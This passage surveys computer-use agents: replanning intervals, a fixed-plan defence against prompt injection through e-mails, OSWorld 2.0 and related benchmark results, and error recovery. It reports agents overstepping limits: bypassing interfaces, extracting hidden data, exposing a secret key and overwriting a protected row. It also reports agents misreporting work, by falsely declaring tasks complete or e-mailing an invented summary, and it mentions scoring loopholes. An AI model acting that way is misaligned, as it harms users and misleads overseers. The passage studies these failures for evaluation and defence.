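Every revision takes time and at least one call to a model. MACU's planner cost from $0.21 per task on OSWorld to $0.90 per task on Odysseys. The calls can also become slower during a run. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), which studies agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, notes that each request to the planner carries recent observations, records of failures and messages from other agents. As these accumulate, the planner takes longer and its delays become harder to predict. The paper proposes a controller that decides at each opportunity whether to replan, and limits how much text the planner reads and how long it may take.

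*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that runs from computer use to robots, lists the right interval between revisions as an unsolved problem. A rough calculation at least gives its scale. Suppose a review costs as much as $h$ steps, relevant news arrives with probability $\lambda$ at each step, and the agent reviews its plan every $m$ steps. News then waits about $m/2$ steps on average. If the agent wastes all its work during the wait, the extra cost per step is

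$$\frac{h}{m} + \frac{\lambda m}{2},$$

which is lowest when $m = \sqrt{2h/\lambda}$. With $h = 3$ and one relevant e-mail expected in the 493-step expense run, the best interval is 54 steps, close to the 49-step average of the ten sub-goals in the task graph. At that interval, reviews and wasted work add about 0.11 steps for each useful one. Reviewing after every action would add 3, and waiting until the end would add 0.5.

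The formula overstates the waste, because much of the work done after the e-mail arrives would not depend on its contents. It also treats all steps alike, although missing new information does much more harm once the submission is made. The planner should therefore check for new information just before submitting, even if it reviewed the plan recently.

Frequent reviews also make needless changes more likely. MACU's instructions tell the planner that rewriting the graph without good reason is worse than leaving it alone, and they rule out cosmetic edits and sub-goals added just in case. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this restraint: when people or other agents rely on the announced plan, every changed action burdens them, so keeping a repaired plan can be better than switching to a new one that is otherwise superior. But each repair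 makes later changes harder, until starting a new plan is less of a burden than repairing the old one again. In the expense claim, the researcher relies on the amounts they approved, so correcting the hotel bill justifies a second approval, but splitting it into separate lines just to change the layout does not.

The most serious drawback is that the agent can lose track of the original goal, because the planner may drop something each time it rewrites the list. Suppose it has a one in a thousand chance of dropping a necessary sub-goal at each revision and never restores it. About 1% of runs would lose a sub-goal after ten revisions, and 39% would after 493. Mobile-Agent-v3 is vulnerable to this because it revises after every action and treats an empty list of pending sub-goals as success, so a dropped sub-goal looks the same as a finished one.

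Agent S2, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MACU give the planner the original request at every revision, which should make such losses less likely. A stricter safeguard would keep the success criteria outside the plan, where revisions can't change them, and reject any new plan that leaves a criterion without a sub-goal.

### Fixing the plan before reading the screen

The planner should react to the hotel's e-mail, but anyone can send the researcher an e-mail, so a planner that changes its plan because of what it reads is open to prompt injection. Unlike Agent S2's planner, the one in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the whole plan before the agent looks at anything, and it never sees the screen.

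The plan is a short program with branches for the situations the agent might meet. A second model reads the screen, but it can only answer the questions in the program, for example by describing a window, giving the position of a button or judging whether a statement is true. Ordinary software runs the program and uses the answers to select a branch. For the expense claim, part of the plan might look like this:

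```
seen = summarize_screenshot("e-mails from the Menlo Park hotel")
if verify_hypothesis(seen, "there is a corrected receipt") == "OK":
    replace_receipt()
    correct_amount()
ask_user_to_approve()
submit_report()
```

The names `replace_receipt` and `correct_amount` stand for longer sequences of the same kind. In each one, the agent observes the screen, checks that the situation matches the plan's assumptions, and only then acts.

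Because the planner can't see the screen, its plan has to cover many possible situations. Plans averaged 213 lines, with 41 function calls and 40 branches, and a typical run left about half of the plan unused. On 60 tasks, agents solved 35 in up to three attempts when the planner used the observe, verify and act method, compared with 11 when it had only general instructions and no function for verifying a statement.

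In return, the agent gains a guarantee that nothing on the screen can add an action the planner didn't write or change the conditions under which the program performs one. Critics and verifiers can only make such interference less likely. The guarantee doesn't cover the answers, so a misleading screen can still cause the program to take the wrong branch or click in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the answers with the page's code and with a second model's reading, but neither check was dependable. Another advantage of a fixed plan is that the user can read it before it runs.

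This reduces the agent's performance considerably. According to the abstract, the system keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in the ordinary way. The protected agent solved 56.9% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 28.4% on the first attempt, and a user has no benchmark script to identify the successful attempt. Claude might not have solved all 109 tasks again either, so the true loss is somewhat smaller than the first-attempt figure suggests.

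The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 19% for smaller models, which again depends on repeated attempts. On the 339 OSWorld tasks that scripts can grade, the protected agent with UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 15.0% on the first attempt and 22.7% in up to three. UI-TARS alone solved about 17.7%, calculated from its published score. Tasks that span several applications were the hardest, and the protected agent solved 11 of 100 in up to three attempts.

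Foerster and colleagues also tested a version whose planner writes one instruction at a time, without seeing what the earlier ones returned. Calling the planner more often without giving it new information made little difference to success on the 60 tasks. This version solved 66.7% in five attempts, compared with 65.0% for the fixed plan. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the fixed plan used 1.88 times as many.

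The approach can't handle tasks in which what to do depends on what appears on the screen. A branch can deal with a corrected receipt because the planner can foresee one. It's much harder to foresee that the company's rules require a signed form for hotels above a certain price, or that Stanford will write to say it has already paid for one night. An agent with a fixed plan would have to stop and ask the researcher.

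One compromise would be to let the planner revise how the agent searches for receipts and reads the bank site, while a program written in advance controls submissions, payments and outgoing messages. The hotel's e-mail could then change the amount in the draft, but no e-mail could make the agent submit the claim without approval or send money. None of these studies tested such a combination. Deceptive content could still put wrong amounts in the draft, so the researcher would still need to compare them with the receipts.

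## How often agents complete long tasks

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, contains 108 tasks. One is the recorded expense claim, which the agent failed with a score of 0.76. On the other tasks too, agents often earn much of the credit without finishing.

### What OSWorld 2.0 measures

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The tasks use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that the developers host themselves, including imitations of e-mail, banking and team-chat services. About 65% of the tasks need at least two applications. The rest involve detailed work in a single application, such as a video editor or an engineering program.

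In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working, like the e-mail in the expense claim. Six tasks have a screen that keeps moving, and six test whether the agent asks for missing information. A simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

Before release, two people worked through each task to confirm that it was solvable. The developers also ran several agents on the tasks to find loopholes in the scoring. For example, if a checker tested only the stops on a route, an agent asked for a walking route could earn credit for a driving route.

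At the end of a run, the benchmark compares the final state of the machine with an average of about 27 checkpoints. Programs do most of this, and language models decide 11.5% of the total score, on questions such as whether an e-mail suits its context. If task $i$ earns a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the two overall scores for $N$ tasks are, in the form used by *RSIAgent* (2026),

$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1].$$

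The last term is 1 if the agent met every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that scores 1, 0.76 and 0.40 on three tasks therefore has an average partial score of 72% but a full completion rate of 33%.

In a run from *OS-Omni* (2026), another benchmark of long tasks, an agent made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. Most of the work was right, but the traveller would still have had to cancel the duplicate and make the missing booking.

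### Results at launch

Each agent could take up to 500 steps per task. Opus and GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step, while the other two models in the table sent one at a time.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
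| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the original benchmark (XLANG Lab, *OSWorld*). By August 2026, the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2%. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that a near-perfect score on the older test would show that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux. That ability is useful, but it doesn't imply that the model can finish a two-hour job.

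Agents made considerable progress on the tasks they failed. Judging by its two scores, Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it didn't complete. Raising the step limit mostly added partial credit. When the limit for Opus 4.7 with single actions rose from 300 to 500 steps, its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its full completion rate rose by only 0.9 points, or one task. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

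Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison fully completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

### Standings in late 2026

The full completion rate more than doubled within about three months. Claude Opus 5 leads the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, with 44.3% full completion and a 77.7% partial score. Hu and colleagues cite the same figures from September. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists higher results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic tested that model on updated task files, a revision it calls OSWorld 2.1.

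OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but the results table in its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, labels this a partial score on the offline subset. That subset contains the tasks that work without internet access, and *RSIAgent* counts 82 of them.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.7% | 81.8% | Updated task files, mean of five runs |
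| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.8% | 80.7% | Same as Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Highest entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 72.6% | Offline subset, best effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not published | 70.2% | Offline subset, run by OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not published | 69.2% | Offline subset, best of three runs |

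The Gemini figure comes from Steel.dev, whose leaderboard collects published results and notes how each tester obtained them. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points on the offline subset. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

A partial score of 72.6% gives only a very rough idea of how many tasks an agent finished. Three systems with partial scores between 69% and 74% fully completed 28%, 33% and 39% of tasks. The choice of score can therefore change the ranking. Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because that score separates them more clearly.

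Results for a single model also vary between tests. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at maximum effort with several actions per step, with full completion rates of 44.3% and 31.4%. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, which may account for part of that gap. A difference of a few points between models tested by different companies is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

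In early December, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no OSWorld 2.0 entries for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It listed pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of professional work. These are a poor substitute for OSWorld 2.0 results, because only about a third of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam use graphical software as the main tool.

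### How the agents failed

OSWorld 2.0 reviews runs from all seven model families in the launch tests and identifies five recurring problems, few of which involved basic clicking or coding.

The first was missed information. In one task, an agent had to process purchase orders while new chat messages changed the rules. One message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later one changed the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents treated such messages as background and kept following the old rules.

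Agents also guessed or continued without information they should have asked for. In the weaker runs of a visa task, agents submitted an incomplete application although the simulated user could have supplied the missing financial evidence. Only six tasks directly test whether agents ask for missing information, so the benchmark gives a rough measure of this ability at best. On these tasks, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%.

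The second problem was timing. One travel site shows a pop-up that moves around the page. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved.

A lack of specialist knowledge caused the third kind of failure. Agents given an engineering drawing of a bracket built a plausible model with the wrong geometry because they lost track of which dimension belonged to which part.

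In the remaining two patterns, agents submitted their work without checking important details, or forgot facts they had collected early in the run. The expense claim had both problems, with errors in the daily allowance and the attachments.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed the same purchase-order task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed an approval that had arrived by chat.

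The developers also labelled what agents were doing in each stretch of five steps. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the activity for each of five models, including Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3. The developers expect large gains from more self-repair. Too little repair may cause failures, but agents may also repair little because they don't notice their mistakes.

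These findings describe models from the first half of 2026. Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 came later, and the mix of failures may have changed as completion rates rose.

Neither score includes harmful side effects, which the developers audit separately. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, as the user had asked, but exposed a secret access key along with it. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of runs and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%.

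### What sub-goal scores add

OSWorld 2.0 grades the final state, so it can't show where in the run an agent went wrong or how many steps it wasted. *OSWorld-Pro*, which NVIDIA published in September 2026, grades the run itself. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 sub-goals, and each sub-goal depends on earlier ones.

NVIDIA first had people label each step of recorded runs. An annotator noted which sub-goal the step was aimed at, whether that sub-goal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's answers. The work took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

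The team then tested how well language models' judgments matched these labels. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read a whole run in one request. The table uses macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight and has a maximum of 100.

| Judgment about a step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal it is aimed at | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the sub-goal is possible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
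| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether it completes the sub-goal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Over whole runs, the judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a sub-goal, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. It was much worse at recognising impossible sub-goals. People marked 15.3% of the labels as "not possible", while the judge marked only 5.1%.

NVIDIA used this judge to score 14 models by the share of tasks in which they completed every feasible sub-goal. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, followed by Opus 4.7 with 76.7% and Sonnet 5 with 76.4%. The order of the leading models is uncertain, because a one-point gap is three tasks and each task's result depends on about nine of the judge's verdicts, which are each wrong about 6% of the time.

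Opus 5 completed 85.6% of its feasible sub-goals and 75.7% of tasks. If it had failed sub-goals independently, it would have completed a nine-part task only about 25% of the time, since $0.856^9 \approx 0.25$. Most of its missed sub-goals were therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, as one would expect when a single failure blocks everything after it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more sub-goals (93.1%) but slightly fewer tasks (74.8%), so its failures were spread more widely.

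Agents with similar final scores can work very differently. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within two points of each other on completed tasks, but Sonnet took 9.9 steps per completed sub-goal and Sol took 4.9. On sub-goals that turned out to be impossible, Sonnet spent an average of 39.8 steps and Sol 17.8, while Opus 5 gave up after 9.5. But in one run, Opus 5 completed every sub-goal and also spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

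Some weaknesses are specific to one kind of action. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% of Opus 4.8's. The clicks that made no progress often missed the button. Dragging and moving the pointer made progress 41.0% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 74.3% for Opus 4.8, although the two models' task scores differ by just one point. These percentages depend on the judge's verdicts about progress, which are among its less reliable ones.

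### The same task, repeated

A user who files a claim every month needs an agent that succeeds every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on tasks from the older OSWorld benchmark. Over ten attempts at each task, Agent S3, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

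To compare agents, they estimate the chance that $k$ runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the reported figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeded in eight of ten runs has an 80% success rate, but the estimate for three successes out of three is 56/120, or about 47%.

The next table gives the results for three models, first in ordinary conditions and then with two changes to the test:

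| Model | One run | All three runs | All three, cosmetic changes to the screen | All three, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 succeeded three times in a row on 61.2% of tasks. The figure would have been only 35% if it had a 70.2% chance of success on every task, but it solved many tasks reliably and others rarely. Changes that made no difference to the task still lowered its score by 5.5 points.

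Clearer instructions helped all three models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote them with the help of the grading scripts, so the agents had a more exact description of what the scripts checked. Real users don't have such scripts, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

Removing randomness from the models' choices did not consistently improve their results. Among three smaller models, the three-run success rate rose for two and fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Reusing the same high-level plan in every run brought that model back to 21.9%.

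Refining the plan raised success rates for some models but not all. Two rounds of refinement, starting from the clearer instructions, raised GPT-5's three-run success rate from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Sonnet's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%.

These models are older than the current leaders, and the tasks are short. But on long tasks too, the share of tasks an agent completes in every run can't exceed the share it completes on average. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.7% over five runs of OSWorld 2.0, so it can have completed at most 48.7% of the tasks in all five.

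### Length or kind of demand

Length clearly matters, since completion at launch fell from over 20% on the shortest tasks to zero on the longest. If length were the only cause, and agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human working time, an agent that completed 24% of half-hour tasks would complete about 6% of one-hour tasks ($0.24^2$). Even if it completed 24% of all tasks shorter than an hour, it would complete at most about 11% overall, because 70% of the tasks take longer. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and Opus 4.7 up to 18.2%, so success fell more slowly with length than a constant failure rate predicts. This suggests that some long tasks are easy for agents and some short ones hard.

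The developers' own comparison supports this. They called a task hard for agents if five models' average partial score on it was below 0.3, and easy if the average was above 0.7. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents. Of those that take less than 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard and only 11.1% were easy, though this group is small. Closing a moving pop-up, for example, is trivial for a person but difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots.

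The developers conclude that agents struggle most when they have to find information that isn't in the request and keep it up to date, which means inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between sources and noticing changes. The evidence comes mainly from Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, and is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 45.1% on tasks that change during the run, but scored slightly lower on tasks that require visual precision (43.9%) or media editing (44.0%). GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% on visual precision, so the hardest demands differ between models.

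The two explanations are difficult to separate with these tasks, because a longer task usually has more facts to find and more items to track. A cleaner test would vary length while keeping those demands the same.

In OSWorld-Pro, unfamiliar software was often a bigger obstacle than the number of applications. Eleven of the 14 models did worst on the group of tasks with unusual Linux versions or desktops. Opus 4.8 completed 68.4% of these, compared with 83.5% of the tasks that span at least four applications. The other three models, Opus 5 and two of the GPT-5.6 models, did worst on the tasks with many applications.

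The operating system also makes a large difference. On Linux, all three frontier models tested in *OS-Omni* did better than people, but the best result was 25.6 points below the human level on macOS and 33.5 points below on iOS. An agent's results on Linux, where OSWorld and its successors run, therefore poorly predict its results on macOS or iOS.

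## Planning errors that stay hidden, and recovery from them

The mistake that makes a run fail can come long before any sign of trouble. In a run that Hu and colleagues recorded, the agent EvoCUA-32B had to find the wage on the user's most recently filed tax return. The tax site listed the 2024 and 2023 returns on the same page, and at step 24 the agent opened the 2023 return. The click worked and opened the right kind of page, but the agent never went back for the 2024 return.

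Suppose the user had also wanted the wage copied into a spreadsheet and used in a loan application. The run might then have continued like this, with everything after step 24 invented:

| Step | What the agent does | What is on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Opens the 2023 return | A genuine wage statement |
| 31 | Copies the wage into the spreadsheet | A plausible number in the right cell |
| 45 | Enters the spreadsheet's figure in the loan form | A form with no error messages |
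| 70 | Compares the form with the 2024 return before submitting | Two wages that don't match |

The root cause of a failed run is the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which it could still have completed the task. Here that is step 24. If the root cause is at step $t_r$ and the first clear evidence of the error appears at step $t_e$, the delay is

$$h = t_e - t_r,$$

or 46 steps in this example. The agent may take even longer to notice, or never notice at all. By step 70, the wrong wage is in two places, and an agent that keeps only 20 screenshots has lost its picture of the page that listed both returns.

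### Tracing errors to their cause

Locating a root cause requires knowing the correct value at each stage of the task. CUA-Recovery, a benchmark from October 2026, gets these values from the tasks in MyPCBench, a simulation of Michael Scott's desktop. A language model rewrote each task as a graph of operations, and a program ran the graphs on fresh copies of the desktop. Of the 184 tasks, 135 passed the checks.

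Hu and colleagues then linked tasks by removing a value from one task's instruction, so that it had to come from another task's result. A mistake in the earlier task therefore carries over into the later one. The 477 resulting workflows have medians of three original tasks and 22 operations. Running a workflow's graph gives the correct value at every point.

To test whether the workflows could expose errors, a program changed one intermediate value at a time, for example by shifting a date or leaving out a fee, and reran the remaining steps. In one batch of 17,857 changes, checks later in the workflow caught 26%, and the final check caught another 5%. A further 36% were detected only by comparing the results with known correct ones, which an agent working for a real user doesn't have. The remaining 33% went undetected. Hu and colleagues kept the workflows that exposed at least half of the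 changes.

The test set uses 619 failed runs by six agents, covering 100 workflows. Annotators confirmed the root cause of each failure and the first clear evidence of it. Experts also repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that each case had a single root cause. The system then replayed the runs and stopped 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, which gave 2,250 test states. From each state, the agent that had made the mistake took over again with its own history, up to 100 more steps and no warning that anything was wrong.

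### Which errors stay hidden

| Kind of root cause | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | Misreading a value, misjudging how much work is done |
| Termination | 23.5% | Stopping too early, running out of steps |
| Planning | 21.2% | Using the wrong records, inventing data, pursuing the wrong goal |
| Execution | 19.1% | Missing a button, typing the wrong text |

Planning and perception together account for 57.3% of the failures. The wrong tax year is a planning error. In another, GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and e-mail the summary to a colleague for approval. It sent a summary with an invented work plan, collaborators and deadline without ever opening the document. In a perception error, EvoCUA-32B counted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies.

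The boundaries between these groups are debatable. The perception group includes "ineffective actions", which achieve nothing useful and make up 12.6% of all failures. Without them, planning and perception account for 44.7%. More than half of the runs in the termination group ran out of steps, which describes how they ended but not why.

The median delay was 17 steps, and 78.1% of the errors took at least three steps to show. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open the user's order history at step 3, but the error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that the task was complete. Clear evidence of the error appeared in 602 of the 619 runs, and in 361 of those it first appeared at the final step. The median therefore depends partly on how long the runs were, and the same errors might have stayed hidden longer in longer tasks.

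### Bad plans and forgotten constraints

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how failures arise as tasks get longer. They lengthened short tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 runs on websites, command lines, databases and a simulated robot. A language model sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories. Its labels agreed well with one expert's on 40 failures (kappa = 0.84), though two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

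An agent can split a goal badly. In one failed database run, the user wanted several statistics about a county's high schools, including enrolment, test results and the largest school, but the agent wrote a single query that only counted the high-poverty schools. An agent can also put steps in the wrong order, as in the paper's example of one that deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data. In another of the paper's examples, an agent forgets a constraint: it filters a shop for new products but, after a lot of browsing, puts a refurbished one in the cart.

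Planning errors caused 74.9% of the failures on websites and 36.7% of those on the command line. These shares can't be compared with the 21.2% in CUA-Recovery, because Wang and colleagues also count wrong individual actions as planning errors.

The paper calls forgotten constraints a dominant problem on long tasks, but its figures don't support this. Forgetting, limited memory and false assumptions together caused 20.8% of GPT-5 mini's failures, and limited memory alone caused 18.3%. That leaves at most 2.5% for forgotten constraints. The same subtraction leaves at most 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The true share could be higher if the judge labelled some failures as planning errors when a forgotten constraint had caused the bad plan. The paper also breaks the shares down only by domain and model, so they don't show whether the mix changes as tasks get longer.

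### Noticing and repairing inherited errors

In CUA-Recovery, a language model read the agent's first few pieces of reasoning after each takeover and decided whether the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the six takeover points. An agent counted as fully recovered if it met every criterion in at least one of three tries.

| Agent | Test states | Noticed the error | Recovered fully |
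|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

An agent's skill at ordinary tasks poorly predicted how often it noticed its own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the MyPCBench tasks at least once in three tries, but OpenCUA-72B, which solved 5.1%, noticed its own errors more often.

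The six agents noticed only 13.9% to 26.1% of errors when they took over immediately after the wrong action, even though the relevant screenshot was still in their history. Missing screenshots therefore can't be the main reason why agents overlook their errors.

The screenshot drops out of the history between 20 and 25 steps after the root cause. With a takeover at 25 steps instead of 20, GPT-5.5 detected more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but recovered from fewer (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the symptoms become easier to see while the cause becomes harder to find. Their explanation is plausible but far from proven, because the two takeover points cover different failures. A takeover at 25 steps is possible only if the error stayed hidden at least that long.

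The strongest agents also have the fewest test states. GPT-5.5 has 69 across six takeover points. At most 13 of these can be at 20 steps, since every failure tested there should also appear at the earlier points. The benchmark's best recovery result is 25.5%, but no whole number of successes out of 13 or fewer gives that figure, so either it involves some kind of averaging or one of the published counts is wrong.

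Noticing an error helped surprisingly little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Many agents identified the problem but left the wrong data in place or corrected only part of it. The true benefit may be larger, because an agent that recognised its mistake later in the run counted as unaware. The 15.6% and 12.2% figures come from a programmed check of single runs and are higher than the average of about 7% for full recovery in three tries, so the two measures must use different standards.

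The results don't show how often agents repair mistakes in general. A mistake became a test case only if the agent had failed to undo it in the original run, so the test excludes the errors that agents routinely fix. All the workflows also come from one fictional user's desktop, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

### Training agents to recover

Agents could learn from examples how to recover from planning errors, but most existing training data mainly contains execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button. Execution errors usually show in the next screenshot. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 runs from each of two earlier datasets and attributed 84.3% and 71.2% of the errors to execution.

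They therefore built a training set from failures on 377 other workflows. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continued each failed run with a hint that identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, a stronger hint added the evidence that contradicted the agent's belief, and a third hint also identified the affected data. If the model still failed, a teacher model tried once. The system kept the first continuation that passed the final check and removed the hint so that the model would learn to find the error on its own. This gave 8,577 examples.

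Another copy of the model was trained on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The first three columns below are averages over the takeover points, and the last two show the share of ordinary tasks solved at least once in three tries.

| Training data | Noticed the error | Partial score | Recovered fully | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
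| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The model learned more from recovery examples than from successful runs. The improvement on Odysseys is especially encouraging because the training did not use its live websites. But the model still recovered fully in only 1.9% of cases. The abstract omits this figure, though it reports the gains in noticing and partial score.

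Part of the advantage may come from the teacher. It made 3,350 attempts, so it could have supplied up to 39% of the recovery examples. A fairer control would use successful runs, with the teacher supplying the same share of them.

The training also helped with other agents' mistakes, at least early on. Immediately after the root cause, the trained model recovered from 16.6% of Kimi-K3's errors, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. At 20 steps, Kimi-K3 did better, recovering from 23.1% compared with the trained model's 15.2%.

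### Stalls and silent drift

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stalls, in which the agent repeats itself or makes no progress, from silent drift, in which it keeps taking reasonable actions after departing from the user's goal. Opening the wrong tax return is an example of drift. In an extreme stall from CUA-Recovery, EvoCUA-32B typed a command that never reached the terminal, treated the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row.

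Stalls are easy to detect. Failed runs by two small models lasted 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as successful ones and contained more repeated actions. Drift is harder to count. Wei and colleagues infer it from failed runs in which the agent declared the task done, but an agent that stops halfway also declares the task done.

One system lets a small, cheap model act while two classifiers monitor its recent reasoning and actions. If the first classifier detects a stall, a larger model takes over. The second detects milestones, which are completed intermediate results similar to sub-goals. At each milestone, a larger model reviews the steps since the previous one, with a screenshot from each step, and judges whether the work still serves the request.

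On OSWorld, this system completed 58.2% of tasks at $0.051 each. A version that checked at fixed intervals completed 55.1% at about $0.07 each, using the best of three intervals. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the system completed 58.8% against 52.5%. Milestones seem to be sensible places to check, but the fixed-interval version also lacked the stall detector, so the improvement can't be attributed to milestones alone.

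The stall classifier agreed closely with GPT-5.2's labels and caught 92.0% of the stalls. The milestone classifier found only 64.9% of the milestones, and 59.4% of its alarms were correct. Even a check by the larger model at the right moment could miss the wrong tax year, because the screenshot would show a genuine wage statement. Only another screenshot showing the list of returns would indicate that a newer statement existed.

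### Where extra sub-goals help

The planner could focus its help on the screens where agents often fail. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) finds these screens by building a map from recorded runs. The map groups screens by their function in the task, even if they look different, and stores the success rate for each group and each transition between groups.

Eight agents were tested this way on three phone apps and three websites, and on average 60.4% of their failures occurred in 20% of the groups. Many failures would occur in a few groups anyway, because the busiest quarter of the groups accounted for about half of all actions, on average across two of the apps and one of the websites. The maps typically have only about 11 groups, so 20% means two or three kinds of screen.

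Guidance from a planner can help when it is limited to screens where the agent is likely to fail. When an agent reached a screen resembling one with a failure rate above 60%, a model wrote a sub-goal for the next action. This raised the average success rate per step by 2.8 percentage points. Giving such guidance on every screen lowered the rate by 3.2 points, so a planner can do harm by guiding the agent where it already performs well.

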